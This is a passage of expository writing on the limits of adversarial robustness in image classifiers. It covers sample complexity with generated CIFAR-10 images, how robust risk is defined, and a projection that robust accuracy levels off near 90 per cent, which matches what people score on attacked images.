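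Generated images illustrate this limitation because sample complexity counts only independent examples from the true distribution, and a generator trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images adds none. A learner with unlimited computing power could produce the extra 300 million images itself. The gain from generated images shows that earlier training methods had not used all the information in the original images.

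These experiments also measure constant-in-the-ball risk on photographs, while the exponential bounds concern exact-in-the-ball risk on bit strings, so the steepness of the experimental curves would neither confirm nor refute those bounds.

On CIFAR-10, the results also depend on how robustness is defined. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, and that reaching that level would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the graphics processors used in 2024. They then tested people on attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimate that people would also score only about 90 per cent on attacked images, because roughly one attack in ten changes the image so much that the original label no longer fits. On those images, a classifier that agrees with people counts as wrong, and training it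 on more images with the original labels would only make it disagree with people.
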